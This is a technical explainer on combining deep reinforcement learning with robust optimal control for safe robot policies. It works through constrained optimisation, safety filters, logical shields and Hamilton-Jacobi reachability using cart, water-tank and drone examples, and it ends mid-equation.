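# Deep reinforcement learning combined with robust optimal control for safe robot policies

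## Learning policies and worst-case safety: the background

Deep reinforcement learning produces a controller for a robot by trial and error. A neural network chooses the robot's actions, and an algorithm adjusts the network until the actions score well on a formula the designer wrote. Robust optimal control takes a model of the robot and a bound on everything that might disturb it, and computes how the robot must act so that no disturbance within the bound can cause a failure. Robots have learned skills such as drone racing and walking over rough ground through reinforcement learning, but with no guarantee that they will avoid disaster. Robust control provides that guarantee, but its exact computations become intractable for a machine as complex as a walking robot. Attempts to combine the two methods are now a field of their own, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller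 and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten years of it.

### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, time runs in short steps. At step $k$ the robot is in a state $x_k$, a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. It takes an action $u_k$, for instance a set of motor torques, and moves to a new state $x_{k+1}$. A reward function $r(x_k,u_k)$, which the designer supplies, scores the step. The rule that maps what the robot observes to an action is the policy, written $\pi$. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and training searches for the weights that maximise the expected discounted return:

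$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r(x_k,u_k)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The expectation averages over the random starting state, the policy's randomised actions and any randomness in how the robot's state changes.

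Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart on a track must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. Their reward is the product of three factors, one largest when the pole is upright, another when the cart is near the middle of the track, and the third when the pole turns slowly. This reward is the network's only guidance. After many attempts, the network swings the pole up quickly and keeps it upright. During training, its performance fluctuates and can worsen for a while, partly because the training algorithm deliberately inserts random actions to discover better ones.

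Many algorithms for robots adjust the weights by following a gradient. They run the current policy many times, estimate from these rollouts how $J$ changes with the weights, and change the weights slightly in the direction that increases $J$. The policy gradient theorem makes this possible without a model of the robot, because the estimate needs only the observed returns and the probabilities that the network gave to the actions it took. Raw returns are noisy, so most methods for robots train two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the discounted return to expect after taking action $u$ in state $x$. The algorithm makes an action more likely when its estimated return is above the policy's average in that state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

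Deep reinforcement learning requires more experience than is practical to collect on a physical robot. Engineers therefore usually train the policy in a simulator, randomly varying the simulated physics so that the policy does not depend on one version, and then transfer it to the robot.

Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic" in their table of method families. This is because training raises $J$, an average over sampled rollouts, and a situation that arises in one rollout in a million hardly changes that average unless its score is enormous. The training data may well not contain the situation at all.

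### What robust optimal control asks instead

Robust control drops the average. Its model of the robot has an extra input:

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,d_k),\qquad d_k\in D$$

Here $d_k$ is the disturbance, meaning any bounded influence that the robot does not control: wind, a push, another agent's move, or an error in the model itself. The designer fixes the set $D$ of disturbances that the robot has to withstand, and the failure set $F$ of states that it must never enter, such as a fall or a collision. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review that brings several schools of safe control under one theory, write the requirement as

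$$x_k\notin F\quad\text{for all }k\ge 0\text{ and all }d_0,d_1,\ldots\in D.$$

A policy that fails under one admissible sequence of disturbances does not meet the requirement, however improbable that sequence may be.

It might seem enough for the robot to check, at each step, that its next state is not a failure. A cart rolling towards a wall shows why it isn't. Let the wall be 10 m away and let the brakes slow the cart by at most 4 m/s². The failure set consists of the positions beyond the face of the wall. The margin, a number that is negative inside the failure set and otherwise measures the distance from it, is simply the distance to the wall. From speed $v$, full braking stops the cart after $v^2/(2\cdot 4)$ metres, so it can still stop in time if

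$$v\le\sqrt{2\cdot 4\cdot 10}=8.94\ \text{m/s}.$$

When the cart is 10 m from the wall and moving at 9 m/s, a collision is already unavoidable. Even with the brakes fully on, the cart reaches the wall at 1 m/s.

A set of states is a safe set if it lies outside the failure set and some policy can keep the robot in it forever. Some safe sets are too small to be useful. For example, the states in which the cart stands still short of the wall form a safe set, but a cart confined to them could never move. Designers therefore look for the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can still avoid failure. For the cart, it consists of all combinations of distance $z$ and speed $v$ with $v^2\le 8z$.

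A disturbance, such as a downhill slope of unknown steepness, could cancel up to 1 m/s² of the braking. The guaranteed braking is then only 3 m/s², and the maximum safe speed at 10 m from the wall falls to $\sqrt{2\cdot 3\cdot 10}=7.75$ m/s. A cart travelling at 8.5 m/s at that distance was safe without the disturbance, but under the full disturbance it hits the wall at 3.5 m/s. A larger bound on the disturbance always restricts the cart's movement more. If the slope could cancel all 4 m/s², only a stationary cart would be safe.

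The cart problem can be solved with one line of algebra. For a general robot, engineers use the Isaacs equation, a recursion that treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game, and usually solve it over a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which, according to Hsu and colleagues, limits the exact method to systems with at most six continuous state variables. With ten grid values per variable, six variables need a million points, and a simulated quadruped with 32 variables would need $10^{32}$.

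### Why penalties and cost budgets still permit failures

Reinforcement learning can handle robots of that size, but subtracting a large penalty from the reward for each failure does not guarantee a safe policy. Suppose the penalty is 1,000, and a short cut along a ledge adds 1 to the reward but ends in a fall once in 10,000 runs. The expected penalty is only 0.1, so the policy with the highest expected return takes the short cut.

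A larger penalty would change that decision. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems in which failure follows within at most $T_f$ steps once it has become unavoidable. It proves that above some finite penalty, every optimal policy is safe wherever safety is possible and performs the task as well as any safe policy can. This threshold grows with $1/\gamma^{T_f}$. For $T_f = 100$, that factor is about 2.7 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 38,000 at $\gamma=0.9$. Designers often cannot compute the threshold, because it depends on the dynamics and on how well a safe policy could do the task. Choosing a very large penalty instead can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. The theorem also assumes an exactly optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates.

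The main alternative keeps reward and danger apart. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step carries a cost $c(x_k,u_k)$ as well as a reward, for example 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a budget $b$, and the policy must maximise its return subject to

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, c(x_k,u_k)\right]\le b.$$

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave the first general-purpose algorithm that trains neural network policies under such a budget and comes with a guarantee of near-satisfaction at every update. The algorithm, CPO for short, replaces the current policy $\pi_k$ by the solution of a small optimisation problem:

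$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}\right]\le b,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_k}$ measures how much more return an action brings than the current policy's average in the same state, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ measures the same thing for cost. The last condition keeps the new policy's action distribution close to the old one's. Within this trust region, the old policy's data still gives usable estimates for the new policy. CPO solves a linearised version of the problem, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If the policy exceeds the cost budget by so much that no nearby policy satisfies it, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost.

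How much does the guarantee promise? Achiam and colleagues proved that after an update the expected cost is at most

$$b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so on paper the overshoot could be very large. CPO did far better than that in simulation, where the team trained a point mass, a 32-variable quadruped and a simple humanoid, and the cost settled close to its limit. Fixed penalties were much harder to get right. When the quadruped had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, a penalty coefficient of 1 gave policies that ran up massive costs, and a coefficient of 5 gave policies that never learned to earn any reward.

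The budget still applies to an average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a budget of 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, so it satisfies the constraint even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They then ran five standard algorithms across three simulated navigation tasks and averaged the cost of each policy's worst ten episodes in a hundred. On the task that all five algorithms attempted, CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth averaged 139. No navigation policy they tested kept the average cost of its worst tenth within budget. On two simulated running tasks, however, several methods did control the bad episodes without giving up return, apparently because safe episodes there were both common and rewarding.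 *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single actions can also be unsafe while the cumulative budget holds.

A budget of exactly zero would close the gap in principle, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero in practically every run. But an algorithm that estimates costs from a finite number of rollouts cannot distinguish an average cost of zero from a small one.

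Designers still use constraints, often for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) note that a walking policy often needs ten or more reward terms, and that finding their relative weights can take months of trial runs. Constraints have a physical meaning. An engineer can read a joint's limits from the robot's description file, and can reuse a rule requiring a trotting gait from one quadruped to the next. With three reward terms and more than ten constraints, they trained policies for six quadrupeds and a biped, changing only one reward coefficient. They could accept failures during training because the robots were simulated. *CaT* (2024) uses a simpler method that ends training episodes at random when the robot violates a constraint. This requires only minimal changes to a standard algorithm such as PPO, and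 it enabled a real Solo-12 quadruped to cross difficult terrain.

Both methods need only a simulator, not a model that can be analysed. This is a large practical advantage over robust control, and it explains why *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) advises using soft constraints during training and a hard filter when the robot runs.

### Robust and probabilistic guarantees

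Between a budget on average cost and a guarantee against every disturbance lies a third possibility, a limit on the probability of failure. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) accordingly ranks constraints in three levels: soft, probabilistic and hard. A probabilistic guarantee assumes that disturbances follow a known distribution and requires

$$P\left(x_k\notin F\ \text{for all }k\ge 0\right)\ge 1-\eta$$

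for some small allowed failure probability $\eta$. Reinforcement learning can work towards such a limit directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, score each training episode 1 if the robot ever leaves a prescribed region and 0 if it does not. The average score is then the probability of a violation, and a policy gradient method can constrain it as it would any other average. Each update follows the direction closest to the one that would most improve the task, among directions that respect the constraint or move the policy back towards it. With this method they trained whole-body skills for a Unitree G1 humanoid and collision-free flight for a small Crazyflie drone, and both policies worked on the hardware without further training.

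Their theorem shows that, with high probability, the constraint violation during training stays below a level that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of rollouts. The probability that this bound holds declines as the number of updates grows. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem offers more than an average-cost budget does, but it still only describes how often the robot fails.

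Whether a probabilistic guarantee is good enough depends on the stakes. A failure probability of one in a thousand per run gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand independent runs. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional failure may be tolerable. They are wary of such guarantees in driving, where the dangerous events are extreme and therefore rare, so a statistical assessment can easily miss them.

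The robust guarantee also has a weakness, because it holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed bound. A cart that approaches the wall at the disturbed limit of 7.75 m/s is safe as long as the disturbance cancels no more than 1 m/s² of braking. If the slope cancels 1.5 m/s², the cart hits the wall at 3.2 m/s, even though the proof is correct. Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions under which a system has to function correctly and safely its operational design domain. These may include weather, roads, times of day or the behaviour of other traffic. Hsu and colleagues extend the term to robots in general and use it to answer the common complaint that formal guarantees promise an impossible absolute safety. They argue that a guarantee only rules out a particular kind of failure, for a particular system, under specified conditions. In a robust guarantee those conditions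 include the set $D$. In a probabilistic one they include the assumed distribution, which can be just as wrong. For example, a probability calculated for calm-weather winds does not hold in a storm.

### The safety filter

A single policy that does its task well and also withstands every disturbance in $D$ is hard to find, and the designer would have to repeat the search for each new task. A safety filter lets the designer handle task performance and safety separately. The task policy can come from any source, including ordinary reinforcement learning. The filter checks each action the task policy proposes and changes any that would endanger the robot.

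Hsu and colleagues show that filters from different traditions share three parts. The fallback policy aims only for safety. The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the robot safe after the proposed action. The intervention scheme determines what the robot does when the fallback policy could not. A switching filter then takes the fallback action, while other filters, such as those with barrier functions, look for the smallest sufficient correction. Some monitors evaluate a function computed in advance, and others simulate the fallback policy forward from the state that the proposed action would produce.

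The obvious fallback policy for the cart is full braking. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the disturbance can again accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 1 m/s². The cart is 10 m from the wall, and the task policy proposes to accelerate towards it at 2 m/s². If the cart is moving at 7 m/s, then after a tenth of a second it will in the worst case be 9.29 m from the wall at 7.3 m/s. The limit at that distance is 7.46 m/s, so the filter allows the action. If the cart is moving at 7.5 m/s, the same action could bring it to 7.8 m/s where the limit is 7.44 m/s, so the filter brakes instead.

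This is a perfect filter, because it intervenes only when the proposed action could take the robot out of the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter always exists in principle and that it still lets the task policy achieve the best safe performance. Nobody can compute it for most robots of practical interest, so designers use stricter filters. How much performance this sacrifices depends largely on the fallback policy. If the cart's fallback used only half its braking power, 2 m/s² minus the disturbance, the filter would start to intervene at 4.47 m/s instead of 7.75 m/s, which would make the cart slower but no less safe.

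What all these filters have in common is a theorem. Let $\Omega$ be the set of states from which the fallback policy keeps the robot out of $F$ forever, under every disturbance in $D$. A monitor is a function $\Delta(x,u)$ that may be non-negative only if the current state is not a failure and the next state is certain to lie in $\Omega$:

$$\Delta(x,u)\ge 0\ \Longrightarrow\ x\notin F\ \text{ and }\ f(x,u,d)\in\Omega\ \text{ for every }d\in D$$

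Whenever the fallback action passes this check, the intervention scheme must ensure that the action the robot takes passes it too. Hsu and colleagues prove that, under this rule, if the fallback action passes the check in the starting state, the robot never enters the failure set, whatever the task policy proposes.

The proof is by induction and is easiest to see with a switching filter. Suppose the robot is in $\Omega$. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is in $\Omega$ by the definition of a monitor. If it fails the check, the robot takes the fallback action, and the next state is still in $\Omega$, because a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe from the current state can also do so from the next one. The same argument applies at every later step, and no state in $\Omega$ is a failure, so the robot stays safe. Every action the filter permits leaves the fallback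 policy able to keep the robot safe, even if that policy is never used.

The definition of a monitor allows it to reject safe actions, which can cause a problem for filters that correct actions without switching. An overcautious monitor could reject the fallback action even in a state from which the fallback policy is safe, and the rule for interventions would then impose no requirement. The designer therefore has to ensure that if the fallback action passes the monitor at one step, it will pass again at the next. Monitors that simulate the fallback policy until it reaches a region where it can stay indefinitely have this property, because the rest of a successful simulation is itself a successful simulation.

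The theorem holds for any task policy, including one that has barely begun to learn. Schoellig and colleagues used a filter throughout cart-pole training to keep the cart within part of the track. The cart stayed within that limit, and the learner reached high returns after fewer interactions than an unfiltered one, though this was a small simulated example with known dynamics.

The theorem also does not specify how the fallback policy is obtained. It can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which might extend the method to robots far beyond the six-variable limit. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between errors in the fallback policy and errors in the monitor. A poor learned fallback policy makes the filter strict, provided that a sound monitor checks it at every step against all the disturbances in $D$. If the monitor is itself a learned critic, the guarantee no longer holds,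 because an error in the network can let a fatal action through.

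## A shield computed from a logical rule

If the designer can describe the environment with a finite number of states, no network has to judge which actions are safe, because a computer can check every state in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to use such a check while a policy learns. The designer supplies a safety rule, written in a formal logic, and a finite model of the environment. From these an algorithm computes a shield, a safety filter that enforces the rule as long as the model is correct. (Model predictive shielding shares the name but checks actions with rollouts.)

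### From a rule to a game

The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn which water levels save heating energy. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

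A list of forbidden water levels cannot express the valve rule, because whether the valve may close depends on when it last opened. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore use linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events:

$$\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level}>0)\ \wedge\ G(\text{level}<100)\\
&\wedge\ G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
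&\wedge\ G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

$G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", where a step lasts one second. The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that. The method accepts only safety rules in the logician's sense, which are rules that can only be broken at a definite moment. "The tank is eventually full" is not such a rule, because however long the tank has gone without filling, it could still fill later.

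A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a machine whose few states record just enough of the past to detect a violation. The tank's automaton has six states plus an error state. In two of them, one for open and one for closed, the valve is free to change. In the other four, it has to keep its setting for one or two more seconds.

The designer writes a second automaton, the abstraction, to describe the water level. It divides the level into 100 one-litre bands and specifies which bands can follow which. The water stays in its band or rises by one or two bands when the valve is open, and stays or falls by one when it is closed. The abstraction must include every change that can happen in the real tank, and may include some that never happen.

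Pairing six valve states with 100 bands gives 600 states. Two more, one for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the abstraction excludes, bring the total to 602. The algorithm uses these as the states of a two-player game. At each turn the environment picks the next band and the shield's side picks the valve setting. If the environment makes a move that the abstraction excludes, the shield's side wins automatically, because the shield's guarantee covers only behaviour within the model.

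To solve the game, the algorithm works backwards from the failures. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that do not break the rule, and repeatedly computes

$$W_{i+1}=\{s\in W_i:\ \text{some action leads from } s \text{ only to states in } W_i\}.$$

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states form the maximal safe set of the game. For continuous states, solving the Isaacs equation gives the corresponding set.

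### The elimination by hand

The procedure is short enough to carry out on a 10-litre tank with the same flows and valve rule. Level $n$ means at least $n$ litres but less than $n+1$. Level 0 counts as dry and level 10 as an overflow, which leaves nine levels. With six valve states each, there are 54 states to examine. The table shows which levels remain after each pass.

| Valve | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
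|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to change | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Open for 2 more seconds | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–5 |
| Open for 1 more second | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Open, free to change | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Closed for 2 more seconds | 1–9 | 2–9 | 3–9 |
| Closed for 1 more second | 1–9 | 2–9 | 2–9 |

The first pass removes levels 8 and 9 wherever the valve has to stay open, because the water could rise two levels and overflow within a second. It also removes level 1 wherever the valve has to stay closed. The second pass removes level 6 with two seconds of inflow left, because the water could reach level 8 with one second left, a state the first pass already removed. A third pass removes no more states.

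The shield allows every action that is certain to lead to a surviving state:

| Level | If the valve is closed and free | If the valve is open and free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | must open | must stay open |
| 2–3 | may open or stay closed | must stay open |
| 4–7 | must stay closed | may close or stay open |
| 8–9 | must stay closed | must close |

Opening the valve at level 4 would be a mistake because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. The same arithmetic gives the thresholds that Alshiekh and colleagues report for the full-size tank, where the shield forbids opening the valve above level 93 and prevents an open valve from closing until the water reaches level 4. In a 7-litre tank, the elimination would remove every state, so the designer would learn in advance that no controller can obey the rule.

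### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. If the shield comes after the learner, it replaces the chosen action only when that action is unsafe, which makes it a switching filter.

When the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, the learner in effect faces a different environment, one without unsafe actions. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary finite environments also converges in this one if the learner can observe the shield's state, such as how long the valve must stay open. However, the algorithm must be able to accept a restricted list of actions. A correcting shield works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that it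 can bias learning.

It is hard to decide how to score an action that the learner chose but the shield replaced. Penalizing the action teaches the learner to avoid it without experiencing its consequences. If the action instead gets the reward that the replacement earned, the learner may keep choosing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Neither option guarantees a final policy that is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training. The learner can also submit several actions in order of preference. The shield takes the first safe one, and the learner can update its estimates for several actions at once.

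The team tested both designs in simulation. In a 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only unshielded learners received negative rewards, and an unshielded learner that faced a large penalty for violations did not reach the top score. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only one learner found the best path. It ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected its choice.

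A simulated car learned to drive around a block with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. A shield for the submarine game *Seaquest* enforced rules about when to surface and did not change the score. For the 2018 conference version, Alshiekh and colleagues added a *Pacman*-like maze, which the shielded learner cleared from the first episode. Computing the shield took less than seven seconds for the maze and about two seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank.

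These results show that a shield need not slow learning down. They are weaker evidence of how much it speeds learning up. In most of the tests a violation also lowered the reward, so the unshielded learners scored worse partly because they committed more violations.

### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. The shield therefore blocks exactly the unsafe actions in the abstraction, but not necessarily in the real system. As with the bound on the cart's disturbance, an assumption that is too mild voids the guarantee. If the abstraction assumed an inflow of 2 litres per second and the real inflow reached 3, the shield would allow the valve to open at level 93, and 9 litres could flow in before the valve was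 allowed to close.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because without a model nobody can tell in advance which actions are unsafe. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, instead learn the model from observed behaviour. A learned model can omit dangers that have not yet occurred, so the guarantee also depends on the data.

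A model may also be right about what can happen without offering any way to avoid all risk. Pranger and Könighofer's software computes shields from models with probabilities. It assigns each action the risk

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold, and if there are none it allows the least risky. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% left only a few violations, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. The threshold applies to each action separately, however, so the risk still accumulates over a run.

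The size of the state space is the harder obstacle for robots, as it is for the Isaacs equation. A shield can reduce this problem because its abstraction can leave out everything that does not affect the rule. The *Seaquest* learner received the full screen as input, but its shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. This helps much less for a walking robot that must not fall, since almost every joint matters. Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has seen few applications in reinforcement learning research. Their own software handles only small state spaces, and support for the robot simulator Isaac Lab is planned but not yet available.

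### When the robot cannot see the whole state

The tank's shield also assumes a reliable gauge. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, drop this assumption by tracking the set $B$ of all states that fit the robot's actions and observations so far. After action $a$ and observation $z$ the set becomes

$$B'=\{s':\ P(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ for some } s\in B,\ \text{and } O(z\mid s')>0\},$$

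where $O(z\mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s'$. The game is now over sets of states, and the shield allows an action only if the rule can still hold from every set that could follow.

Suppose the gauge of the 10-litre tank cannot distinguish level 1 from level 4, and the valve is closed and free to change. Opening the valve is safe only at level 1, and keeping it closed is safe only at level 4. Neither action is safe at both levels, so the shield has to act earlier to avoid this uncertainty.

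The update requires only the set of possible transitions, not their probabilities. For a rule that only forbids states, the model may contain transitions that never occur, but it must not omit any that can. If the rule also requires the robot to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur.

Carr and colleagues tested such shields on six grid tasks. With a basic policy gradient algorithm, the unshielded learner broke the rule in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, and a further 1,023 times after training. The shielded learner never broke it. Switching the shield off abruptly led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, while phasing it out gradually led to only 27 and 5. A policy can evidently learn much of the behaviour that the shield enforces, but not all of it.

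Tracking sets of possible states makes the game far larger. Nine possible water levels form 511 non-empty sets, and each further level roughly doubles the number. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into overlapping parts, compute a shield for each and allow only actions that every shield permits. They tested this on obstacle courses that are very small by the standards of robotics. With 257 states, the division reduced computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. With 401 states, computing a single shield timed out, while the divided one took 1,605 seconds.

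### A logical shield for a robot with continuous motion

Shields usually require a finite abstraction. Other safety filters work directly with the original, often continuous states, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) keep the logic but use a version whose formulas can contain real numbers. They applied it to a simulated robot trained with PPO to navigate unknown surroundings using lidar, which measures distances along a fixed set of rays. One rule forbids a right turn when an obstacle is too close on certain rays. Another limits each forward move to the free distance ahead. A third forbids repeating a recent action in the same place, to stop the robot from oscillating in front of obstacles.

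Such rules can conflict and leave the robot with no permitted action. Before the robot runs, a solver checks that for every possible combination of sensor reading and recent history, at least one action satisfies all the rules. Testing is less reliable because it can miss conflicts. One set of rules caused no conflict in 500 trial episodes, but the solver showed that one was possible.

Four trained policies collided in 1% to 4% of runs without the shield and in none with it, and the shield raised their success rates by two to five percentage points. A policy deprived of its lidar readings collided in 78% of runs. The full shield reduced this to 1% and raised the success rate from 22% to 69%. The remaining collisions involved obstacles that the shield's own lidar rays missed. In a comparison of shielding methods, the team lists its own as not running in real time.

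The rules against collisions cover only the next step. That is enough here because the simulated robot has no momentum. Each command turns and moves it by a chosen amount, and a command of zero leaves it in place. A robot that needs time to brake, like the cart in front of the wall, would need rules that cover more steps.

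## A quadrotor that learns in wind inside a computed safe set

A quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, needs time to stop a fall, just as the cart needs time to brake before the wall. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) computes a safe set and a fallback policy from a simple model of vertical flight, and uses flight data to correct the model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) develops the method further. Its quadrotor learned to follow a changing altitude, starting from a policy that did not turn the motors on. Both papers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the general method for computing the maximal safe set of a robot with continuous motion.

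### A game over the closest approach

The method goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In one of his problems, the driver of a fast car that turns badly tries to run down a slow but agile pedestrian. The outcome is either a win or a loss, so the players have nothing to optimise until the chase is over. Hsu and colleagues describe how Isaacs converted such a "game of kind" into a "game of degree", which has a numerical score. Here the score is the smallest distance between the two during the chase. The driver tries to minimise this distance and the pedestrian tries to maximise it, and the driver wins if it falls below the capture radius. The strategies that are best for the score are also best for winning.

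In robot safety, the disturbance corresponds to the pursuer, and entering the failure set counts as capture. The score is the smallest margin $g(x)$ along the robot's path. The safety value function $V(x)$ is the score starting from state $x$ when the robot's control maximizes the score and the disturbance minimizes it.

A recursion computes this function. With no steps left, the smallest margin is the present one, so $V_0(x)=g(x)$. With $k+1$ steps left, it is either the present margin or the smallest margin over the remaining $k$ steps, whichever is lower. The robot picks its action to raise the second number, and the disturbance then picks its own move to lower it:

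$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d\in D}V_k\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

Each pass can only lower the values. Where they stop changing, they satisfy the Isaacs equation:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

The equation also has false solutions, such as any constant below every margin, so the starting point matters. Starting from $g$ and working downwards leads to the correct solution.

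For continuous time, let a step last $\delta$ seconds and let $f$ now stand for the rate at which the state changes. To first order, the value after one step is $V+\delta\,(\partial V/\partial t+\nabla V\cdot f)$. Substituting this into the recursion and subtracting $V$ gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality, which Fisac and colleagues solved numerically:

$$0=\min\Big\{g(x)-V(x,t),\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d\in D}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\}$$

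### Three passes on a small grid

In a simple example, a drone descends towards the floor in steps of one second. Its state is its height $h$ in metres and its downward speed $v$ in metres per second, both whole numbers. In each step it falls $v$ metres, then the motors can reduce its speed by up to 2 m/s and a downdraught can add up to 1 m/s. For simplicity the drone cannot climb, so $v$ never drops below zero. The margin is the height $h$.

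The table shows the values at a height of 5 m. At any other height, every entry shifts by the difference in height.

| Downward speed | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In the bottom row, the drone falls from 5 m to 2 m in the first second, so pass 1 gives a value of 2. Full thrust against the full downdraught slows its fall to 2 m/s, so it reaches the floor in the next second and pass 2 gives 0. It is then still falling at 1 m/s and ends 1 m below floor level, so pass 3 gives −1. A fourth pass doesn't change the value. In still air, the drone would have stopped 1 m above the floor.

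The finished function contains everything a filter needs. The maximal safe set consists of all states with $V(x)\ge 0$, which here means at least 1 m of height at 1 m/s, 3 m at 2 m/s and 6 m at 3 m/s. The best fallback policy takes the action with the highest guaranteed next value,

$$\pi^*(x)=\arg\max_{u}\min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big),$$

and the switching filter is

$$\phi(x,u)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if }\min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\ge 0,\\ \pi^*(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

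Suppose the drone is at 6 m and falling at 2 m/s. If the task policy proposes not to brake, the drone could be at 4 m and falling at 3 m/s a second later. That state has a value of −2, so the filter applies full thrust instead. If the policy proposes braking by 1 m/s, the drone will at worst be at 4 m and falling at 2 m/s. That state has a value of 1, so the filter allows the action.

### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

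As with the cart, the designer still has to choose a bound $D$ that is neither too wide nor too narrow. Both teams therefore estimated the disturbance in flight, as a function of the state. In the model used by Fisac and colleagues, the vertical acceleration is

$$\dot v=k_T u-9.8+k_0+d(x),$$

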